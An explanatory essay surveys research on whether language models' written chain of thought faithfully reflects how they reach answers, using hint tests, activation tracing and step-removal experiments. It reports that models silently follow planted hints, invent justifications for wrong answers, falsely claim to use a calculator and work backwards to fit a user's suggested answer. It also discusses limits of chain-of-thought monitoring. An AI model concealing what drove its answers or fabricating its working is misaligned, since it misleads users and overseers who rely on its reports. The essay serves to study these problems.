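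Their example is 123 + 392 + 136. To write the hundreds digit, the model needs the carry from the other columns. The tens digits add up to 14, which is 1.4 hundreds, and the units add up to 11, which is 0.11 hundreds. The total is 1.51, so the carry is 1. A small error in the model's estimate of this total would not change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.98 or 1.02 it could easily put the estimate on the wrong side of 1 and make the carry wrong. The model's mistakes fit this pattern. When it added three ten-digit numbers, its digits were often off by one where the true total was close to a whole number, and rarely where the total was about halfway between two.

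Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a higher carry, and the digit changed as they expected. Answers near the borderline needed a smaller push. This evidence is less conclusive than the pattern of mistakes, because they compared cases with the same column total, where a higher carry always means a higher digit and a push towards one is also a push towards the other. The first test in *MIB* gave a misleading result for the same reason.

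None of this makes Claude 3.5 Haiku's account accurate. If it keeps a smooth quantity like the one in Qwen, the units in 36 + 59 would contribute 1.5 tens, and "carried the 1" would loosely describe what it did next. But that would be closer to its rough estimate than to the 1 a child writes above the tens column.

### What about an equation?

Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model adds 36 and 59, but no published study appears to have done the same for a linear equation such as 3x + 5 = 20. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) notes that most research of this kind covers a single step of arithmetic, and that researchers understand very little about how models do several steps without writing them down. Naganna and colleagues leave algebra to future work.

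Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest when they tested their helix on questions of the form "If x – a = 0, what is x?" The helix did slightly worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations with no circular structure built in. The raw activations raised the score for the right answer by 6.70, the general summary by 4.77 and the helix by 4.56. The model may therefore store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The task also requires very little algebra, since the answer is a, which is already in the question.

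A model can work out an intermediate result without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, which it correctly completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9. Other features responded to the multiplication still to come, and when they were active too, the 9 became a step towards 27.

A child who solves 3x + 5 = 20 by first subtracting 5 has 15 in mind for a moment. Nobody has shown whether a model that answers "x = 5" straight away also represents 15 somewhere in its activations or reaches 5 without it.

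### The child and the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply resembles those of the second graders who used a shortcut to solve 18 + 7 – 7 but said they had added and subtracted. In both cases the answer was right, but the explanation described the method people would expect.

The children described a method they had been taught and had used until a minute earlier, so their account was out of date. The model's account may never have been true. Its training data included many descriptions of carrying, but there is no evidence that the model ever carried a 1 when it answered without writing out its working. However, nobody has traced its computation at earlier stages of training.

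A model can be taught more as one would teach a child. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a very small model, with 86 million weights, on an Indonesian classroom method called GASING, which works through a sum from left to right. Every training example spelled out the steps in words. The model first learned to follow the steps. Later in training, it also began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps that led to them, much as a child stops counting on her fingers once she remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. If this is right, a model's written working can stop matching its process even when it learned both from the same text, so separate learning isn't the only possible cause of a mismatch.

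Most of the children soon began reporting the shortcut. But a model with fixed weights could add 36 and 59 a thousand times in separate conversations without becoming any more likely to mention the estimate.

Those fixed weights are a great help to researchers, because the model does its 10,000th sum exactly as it would have done the first. A child who had just done that many would be tired, and probably better at sums. Researchers can also change one feature in the model, such as replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", and run the same sum again to see whether it writes 98. Nobody can do that in a child's head, so researchers had to work out the children's shortcut from clues such as how quickly they answered. That clue would be useless with a model, because each pass involves much the same amount of computation whether the sum is easy or hard.

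## Does a model's written working mention what changed its answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer to 36 + 59 before it described how it had added the numbers. A chain of thought comes before the answer, which is some reason to expect it to be more faithful. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of the same model's written working, only one matched the process the model had used.

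### Three workings traced from the inside

In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64 and got 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it really had computed the square root of 64 on the way, as a person might.

Another problem needed the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. It falsely wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, which suggested that the model was just guessing. They couldn't rule out a calculation, because their method misses some of what a model computes. For example, the model could have improved its guess by using the fact that the cosine of an arbitrary number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, without this appearing in the graph.

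The researchers also tried the cosine problem with a user who claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the answer would be 4 only if the cosine were 0.8. The model wrote 0.8 as the cosine and multiplied it by 5. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then written the steps in the usual order.

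Suppose a child is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and her neighbour whispers that the answer is 6. She might work backwards from 6 and write 3x = 18 as the middle line, even though 20 minus 5 is 15. Her working would be laid out like the balance method, but she would have chosen the middle line to fit the answer.

Two checks support this reading of the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, the working in the cosine problem always ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

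These are three hand-picked examples, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Their method gives them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also couldn't show why the model turned to the user's answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers need a test they can run on thousands of questions without looking inside the model.

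### How the hint test works

Researchers usually use the *hint test* to check whether a model's written working, or chain of thought, mentions what changed its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the clue probably caused the switch. The score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the clue.

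Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models never mentioned the pattern in their written reasoning and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

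Counting the answers a hint has changed is difficult because models generate text partly at random, so an answer can change between two attempts even without a hint. Careful studies measure how often this happens and subtract that rate from the rate of change with the hint.

A hint can also influence a model without changing its answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On average, the hint shifted the log-odds of that answer by a roughly constant amount, which multiplied the odds by a roughly constant factor. If that factor is ten, an option the model would have chosen 30% of the time rises to about 81%, while one it would have chosen 1% of the time rises only to about 9%. The hint is equally strong in both cases, but the hint test will usually record a changed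 answer only in the first. If the hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, the test records no change.

Some mentions are easy to recognize, as when one of the models in Guo's study wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." Most cases are less clear, and there are too many for people to read, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

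### How often models mention the hint

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer. Some hints were correct and some were deliberately wrong. A hint might be a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or it might appear in made-up metadata, a block of background information attached to the question. Other hints were more worrying, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use it.

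On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the message about unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

Workings that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, which suggests that the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. Models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, where a lay user most needs the working.

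Chen and colleagues then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written working and so reveal more in it. Claude mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Instead, they often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right. Neither kind of training rewarded the models for mentioning the hint, so it isn't surprising that they seldom learned to.

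Later results vary widely. Young tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The share of changed answers whose working acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found, but the two studies worded their hints differently and used different judges, and DeepSeek had updated the model in between. A score depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measure of the model's honesty.

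Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A final answer is often much shorter than the working and leaves out most of it, so this gap doesn't establish his suggestion that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Whatever the reason, a user who reads only the final answer will usually miss the acknowledgment.

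Reasoning models seem to be better than models without reasoning training at mentioning what changed their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often, across different types of cue.

Whether a model mentions a hint can depend as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time, but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The helpful hints still affected it, since it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. Perhaps a hint needs comment only when it conflicts with the model's own working. Similarly, a child who sees her neighbour's 5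 may not check it by putting 5 back into the equation, and she would be unlikely to write that down.

### Hints that take some working out

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that a model can use a hint without mentioning it only if the hint is easy to use. If following the hint takes more computation than the model can do in a single pass, the model has to write out the steps, and a reader will see them. They tested this only on Google's Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

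The simple hint was a wrong answer placed in the metadata. The complex hint was also a wrong answer, but encoded as an expression such as (X + D) mod 4. To use it, the model has to number the letters from A = 0, so X is 23 and D is 3, add them to get 26, and divide by 4. The remainder is 2, which stands for option C. The main comparison used only questions that the model could usually answer correctly without a hint.

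All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them in their written working. GPT-5.5 did this most. It chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint, compared with 3 points for two of the open-weight models. With complex hints, the rate of unmentioned following fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but its working almost always showed how it had decoded them.

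This is good news, with two qualifications. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because it is less likely to use a hint it has to spell out, even when it can decode it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The standard for counting a mention also differed by type of hint. With a simple hint, the working had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it openly, but with a complex one it only had to show the decoding.

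Dhoot and colleagues also tried four other kinds of complex hint. Some models could decode some of these without writing anything down, but they usually wrote out the decoding anyway. Since they didn't have to, this may be a habit from their training, and different training could remove it.

The hints lay users include in their questions are mostly simple. For example, "I think it's C, but could you check?" needs no decoding.

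The same study shows why a mention may not be enough. In one version of the open model OLMo 3, about three quarters of the workings that the judge classed as concealing the hint still mentioned the planted metadata. Some discussed a "success rate" in the metadata without disclosing that the model had relied on the answer also given there.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore set a stricter standard. They checked whether the working recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, not merely whether it mentioned the preference. Their questions had no agreed answers. In one, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model could see signs of the user's political views. These signs were either in the user's message or in something the model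 had apparently looked up, such as the user's emails or browser history.

All fifteen models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from the looked-up material, by 8 to 77 percentage points, even though the wording was identical. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from the raw emails or messages than when a summary stated it. A user who has connected an assistant to her inbox may not know which messages it has read, so she has little reason to suspect that one of them biased its advice.

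### Contradictions without a planted hint

The test could exaggerate the problem, because people don't normally add hints to a question to see what a model will do. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) instead looked for unfaithful working in answers to ordinary questions. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one correct answer must be yes and the other no.

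Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. For the first question, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. For the second, it argued that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean much. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might accept it, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and produced an argument to fit.

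The researchers had 4,834 of these pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one question than the other, and its mistakes matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote out long working, on 0.04% (two pairs).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the model that mentioned only a quarter of the hints it used. The two figures are compatible because the 25% is a share of answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, and most pairs had no bias to mention. A model could be biased on very few questions and still never mention the bias.

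Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that there could be another explanation: swapping the two names might make a model recall different facts, from which it then reasons honestly. They think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because probes could detect some of the bias in the activations before the model had written any working. Mirtaheri and Belkin report a similar finding for planted hints in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026). Their probes ran before the first word of the chain of thought, and predicted the model's use of the hint as well as another language model that had read the whole text.

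### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that a chain of thought is not an explanation of how a model reached its answer. It can still be useful because it often improves the answer and gives an expert something to check. They object when researchers treat it as if it showed the model's reasoning. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did so, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

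Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test, the source of much of this evidence, confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of activations, so any account in words has to leave most of it out. The account may leave out the hint, and what it does include could still be true.

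The two sides disagree partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it discloses everything relevant that caused the answer, though it need not describe every activation. By that definition, working that omits a relevant cause is unfaithful. They also require the steps to be correct reasoning, which would rule out Benny's account of how he turned 2/10 into 1.2, even though he described exactly what he did. It seems better to ask separately, as Zaman and Srivastava do, whether the steps are wrong, whether they are invented, and whether something is missing, because a reader needs to know each of these.

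#### Asking sixteen times

To test their view, Zaman and Srivastava had models answer each hinted question 128 times. If a model omits the hint only because it is summarising, they reasoned, then some of its attempts should mention it. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k workings mentions the hint, when all of them come from attempts that switched to the hinted answer. If n attempts switched and c of those mention the hint, then for that question

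faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen workings are silent.

With the Stanford professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made hardly any difference to these three models when the hint was in metadata or was given as black squares marking an answer. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three kinds of hint, but most with the professor hint.

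These figures are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose 100 attempts switched to the hinted answer and only 10 mention the hint. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentions the hint, is about 84%. A lay user reads one working, so the relevant figure for her is 10%.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that their measure, faithful@k, merely picks out the occasional honest attempt. They reply that random honesty wouldn't explain why faithful@k rises steadily with k. But it would, because the formula makes the measure rise whenever at least one attempt mentions the hint and at least one doesn't. They also point out that the results for metadata and black squares stay flat, but that could be because models almost never mention those hints. If models mentioned them once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts would raise the figure only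 to about 1.6%.

The experiment also doesn't show that models leave out hints for lack of space, although the paper's summary says they do. It gave the models more attempts, not more room in each, and in Chen and colleagues' study, the workings that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. The scoring is also unreliable. When the judge marked a working as mentioning the hint, human readers agreed only 36% of the time, and the judge found only 31% of the mentions that the readers found.

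In other experiments, Zaman and Srivastava replaced or swapped the written working and found that it often affected the answer, even when the working didn't mention the hint. This suggests that the working isn't mere decoration, but working can affect an answer without being faithful. In the cosine problem, the model multiplied its written 0.8 by 5 to get 4, so the 0.8 may well have affected the final answer, even though the model had chosen it to reach the user's number.

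### What silence about a hint shows

A pupil who copies 5 from her neighbour and writes out the balance method has misled her teacher, but a pupil who sees the neighbour's 5, ignores it and solves the equation herself has not, even though her working leaves out the same fact. The hint test mostly excludes the second kind of case because it counts only answers that changed when the hint was added. So, except for the few answers that would have changed anyway, any working that doesn't mention the hint omits something that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this omission shows only that the working is incomplete.

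Working that leaves out a hint is incomplete. Whether it is also unfaithful depends on the steps it does contain, and it matters whether the hint was right. A correct hint might lead a model to find a mistake and then solve the problem by the steps it writes down. That working would be faithful but incomplete, like the child's when she glanced at her neighbour's 5 and rechecked her own 6.

Failing to mention a hint is harder to excuse when the hint is wrong. Working that reaches a wrong answer must contain an error, and if the model could have answered correctly by itself, the hint is the most likely reason that the error leads to the hinted option. The child who writes 3x = 18 presents the line as the result of a subtraction when she got it from the 6, which is more than leaving out a detail. Dhoot and colleagues gave only wrong hints, on questions the models could usually answer, so the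 workings in their study that don't mention the hint probably include many like hers. But the test can't rule out that the hint made a model recall a fact wrongly and then genuinely reason from it. Lindsey and colleagues had to look at the activations to tell the difference in the cosine problem.

A lay user can therefore take a mention of her opinion in the working as a warning that it may have swayed the answer, but her opinion may have swayed the answer even if the working doesn't mention it. If she tells a model that she thinks the answer is 6, and it replies with a page of tidy working that ends in 6, she can't tell from the page whether the model would have reached 6 without her suggestion.

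## Does the answer depend on the written working?

The hint test changes the question and checks whether the working mentions the change. Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the working. Suppose a child solving 3x + 5 = 20 has written 3x = 15, and her teacher changes the line to 3x = 18 when she isn't looking. If she is relying on that line, she will write x = 6. If she already had 5 in mind, she will probably write x = 5 anyway.

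### Two routes from question to answer

When a model writes out its working first, information in the question can reach the answer by two routes:

- question → working → answer
- question → answer

A model can always answer directly from the question, without using its working, because the question is still part of the text when it writes the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that in faithful reasoning everything relevant to the answer goes through the working. They break this down into three properties, writing P for the question or prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

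Working is *sufficient* if it largely settles what the answer will be. Formally, this means that H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A given the working C, is low. For example, "3x = 15, so x = 5" is sufficient, unlike "Let's solve this carefully."

Working is *complete* in their sense if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the working provides, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Suppose a user mentions in her prompt that she thinks x is 6, and the model reaches 5 in its working but then answers 6. The working is incomplete because only the prompt explains the 6.

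Working is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. Nobody can establish this just by reading the working, so it takes an experiment.

Working can have one of these properties without the others. If a child remembers that x is 5 but writes out the balance method before answering, her working is sufficient but not necessary.

Written working can have all three properties and still be unfaithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's working in the cosine problem probably had all three, although the model had chosen the value 0.8 to fit the user's answer. So these properties show whether the answer depends on the working, but they don't show that the working is a faithful account.

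### Cutting the working short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the written working of an assistant model with 175 billion weights. In one test they cut the working off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. In other tests they inserted a mistake and let the model carry on from there, reworded the text, or replaced it with rows of dots.

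In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. It was clearly using the altered line, since the correct figure was still in the question.

The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of working doesn't come only from the extra passes. Rewording made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model's choice of words carried hidden, useful information.

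Cutting the working short affected some types of question much more than others. The full working changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without any working, the model could answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems.

Written working can change a model's answers without improving them much. In one set of logic questions, the answers depended on the working more than in any other set except algebra, yet the working raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

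Lanham and colleagues also found that the working mattered less on easier additions, and that larger models relied on it less on most tasks. Their model usually wrote three to six sentences. A current reasoning model may write hundreds, and much of that text can come after it has reached its answer.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a finding that models similar to OpenAI's o1 wrote up to about twenty times as many tokens on trivial arithmetic as models that don't write long working. The o1-like models' first solution was right in more than 92% of cases, but later solutions took up roughly 40% of the tokens.

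Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model's answer becomes predictable. They applied three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS at successive points in the working: using probes to predict the final answer from the activations, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having a second language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first had reached.

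On general exam questions, many of which mainly require recall, the probes and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability stayed the same.

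On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the reader's rate of improvement differed from the probe's as the working went on. A score near 0 means they improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference between reader and probe shrank less on the harder questions than it did for DeepSeek-R1.

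They attribute this behaviour to training, which mostly rewards right answers and gives a model little benefit for stopping early or announcing that it has finished. Their term for it, "performative", could suggest that the model is pretending, but their explanation doesn't require that. Some of the apparent second thoughts also seem to be real. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation about twice as often per step in workings where the probe was less confident. On a question about Python, it favoured the right answer for Python 2 until it noticed that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

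In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three smaller models to answer after each sentence of their working, and found that the answer often settles abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential. Gemma 4's answer settled after only 13 to 23% of its working, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43 to 68%.

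They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers written before the answer settled, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of those written afterwards, it did so in 95%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second group of runs still contained all the correct early working, while the first contained nothing after the altered part that might have exposed the mistakes. The later text also had some effect on the answer, since changing half of its numbers reduced the figure to 72%.

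Much of this late text is rechecking. A child who puts 5 back into 3x + 5 and gets 20 doesn't change her answer, but the check would have shown her the mistake if she had written 6. Removing the check shows that it made no difference this time, but doesn't show that it was useless to her.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. Both could be right, because Scalena's team left out cases where the model was correct without any working. This removed many of the easy questions on which working is most likely to be unnecessary.

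### Taking out one step at a time

Cutting the working short shows whether the first part of it is enough to reach the answer. Removing a single step and keeping the rest is a stricter test, as *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) points out, because it shows whether the model needs that step.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by removing one sentence of the working at a time and counting how often the answer changed. They also compared each model's accuracy with and without the working, and distinguished three modes of dependence. The table gives an example of each from their results.

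| Mode | Accuracy gained from working | Steps whose removal changes the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | 43 points | 89% | Nemotron-Ultra on school mathematics |
| Scaffolding | 55 points | 4% | DeepSeek-V3.2 on school mathematics |
| Decoration | −1 point | 11% | DeepSeek-V3.2 judging whether reviews are positive |

In scaffolding, writing something out helps, but no particular sentence seems to matter much. In decoration, the working doesn't noticeably help. Most general-purpose models fell into one of these two modes. Removing a step changed GPT-5.4's verdict on a review only 0.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a medical question 1.7% of the time. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rates were 88.3% on reviews and 87.5% on school mathematics. The paper attributes such high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

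The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. In another test, Basu and Chakraborty gave each model the review with just one of its reasoning steps and asked for a verdict. O4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. There were two possible verdicts, so it would have had to reverse itself almost every time, even though it still had the review. More likely, many of its replies contained no verdict that the scoring program could read, and the test counted these as changes. Basu and Chakraborty report a similar problem with Claude on news articles, where correcting the scoring program cut the figure from 73% to 3.5%.

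The low figures may also be misleading because the prompts included the original question along with the remaining steps, so a model could work out the missing step again. If someone deletes 3x = 15 from a solution but leaves 3x + 5 = 20 at the top, a competent child will still answer 5, even if she relied on the deleted line the first time.

Working can also contain more than one route to the answer. If a child solves the equation by balancing and again by trying numbers, no single deletion will remove both solutions, so two routes are enough to explain a figure of 0.1%. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation because they think it would require at least 1,000 independent routes, but their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum.

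The study is good evidence that individual sentences are often replaceable on easy questions, but much weaker evidence for its ranking of models and its conclusion about training.

### What one step adds to the chance of the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid tampering with the text. They stop the model partway through its working, let it continue from there 50 times, and count how often it ends with its original answer. They then do the same from a point one step later. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

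advantage = chance of the final answer with the step − chance without it.

"Without it" means the model writes a new continuation from just before the step, which may include much the same step again.

The main example is a small Qwen3 model solving a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Much later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both remarks look like careful checking, but the first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

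Fifty reruns give only a rough estimate, so comparing two neighbouring points would reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Du and colleagues therefore pooled the reruns from stretches of working where the chance stayed level, and looked for steps at which it jumped. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had moved the chance by more than 10 points. When they identified these steps from half of the reruns and checked them against the other half, 97 to 99% held up.

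Consequential steps were rare. When the smallest model worked through the main set of mathematics problems with its long-reasoning mode off, they made up 1.8% of the steps it wrote. Almost every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one, while responses to school problems were less likely to contain one.

#### Can a reader pick out the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues asked other language models to judge how much each step in a response mattered. The judges saw the question, the correct answer, the complete response and the step being judged. Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but even the best scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the reruns.

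The researchers then trained models for the task. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60% of the steps that the stronger of these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling. In responses that ended in a right answer, only 8 to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. The better result for wrong answers may be partly due to an easy clue, since the decisive step was often the one where the response suddenly gave its final answer.

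The study used language models of modest size as judges and didn't test people, but it gives a lay user little reason to trust her impression of which line solved the problem. A step that reads like a breakthrough may have changed nothing, and the text alone isn't a reliable way to tell.

#### A required step can have no advantage

A low advantage is easy to misread, because a line can have one even when the model never succeeds without it. Suppose a model solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 15 as its next line in 90% of reruns and then always gets 5. In the other 10%, it writes something else and always gets a wrong answer. The model's chance of reaching 5 is 90% just before the line 3x = 15 and 100% just after it, so the line's advantage is only 0.1.

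Du and colleagues give a formula for the comparison a teacher might have expected, between writing this step and writing a different one:

difference = advantage / (1 − probability of writing the step).

Here that is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the line accounts for the whole difference between success and failure. If the model wrote 3x = 15 every time, the advantage would be zero, because a model stopped just before the line would always go on to write it. Advantage measures how much a step changes the expected outcome, so it is most informative when the model could easily have written a different step.

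#### Likely to be solved, or already solved?

The same caution applies to the start of the working. The smallest model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 24% of responses with the long-reasoning mode off, and in 61% with it on. Du and colleagues infer that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

Each rerun from the first step still writes its own working, so a high chance of success at that point shows only that the model is likely to succeed if it can carry on writing. Similarly, a teacher may be 98% sure that a good pupil will solve a page of equations before the pupil starts writing, but the pupil still has to solve them.

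Forcing the model to answer immediately would show whether its answer depends on the written working. Suppose a model solves a long system of equations in 49 of 50 reruns, but almost never gets it right when it has to answer at once. Its chance of success is 98% before it writes anything, yet it does nearly all of the computation while writing. Du and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the paper, noting that a step in evaluating a logical expression can be necessary and still have zero advantage.

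A probe's prediction has the same limitation, because the probe could predict the answer the working will lead to before the model has reached it. Boppana and colleagues have stronger evidence on the exam questions, because DeepSeek-R1 could usually give its final answer when they cut its working short.

### When the working has to carry the computation

A model answering 3x + 5 = 20 may need no written working. It could do the two small calculations in a single pass, or it could remember the answer, since textbooks contain thousands of similar equations. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to detect memorized answers by making models answer hard questions without working. They are much more likely to be right if they saw the question in training.

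A long system of equations, however, can require written working. Suppose it begins a = 4, b = 3a − 5 and c = 2b + 1, and continues like this for forty variables. The model needs a to find b, which is 7, and b to find c, which is 15. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so the model can't finish a long enough chain in one pass. If it writes down each value, later passes can continue from there.

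This is the basis of the argument by Scott Emmons and colleagues that a chain of thought becomes useful for monitoring a model when the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning. A model that can find the answer in one pass may make up working to fit it, but a model that can't has no answer to fit until the working produces one.

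Cutting late steps has mixed effects for the same reason. According to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), late steps are mostly padding on tasks where the model settles on an answer early, but cutting them removes real computation when the model is still working the answer out.

However, the model may not need its working even when a problem is hard. If a user adds "I think the last one is 41" after her forty equations, the model can reply "41" without solving anything, and any working it writes may be made to fit her answer.

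A model can also rely on its written working without relying on the steps that appear to support its conclusion. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps logically support each later one, then measure how much the model relies on those steps and how much on the rest of the text. Answers that relied more on the rest of the text tended to be less certain, but that reliance had little consistent connection with whether they were correct. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model reached it through the steps that appear to support it.

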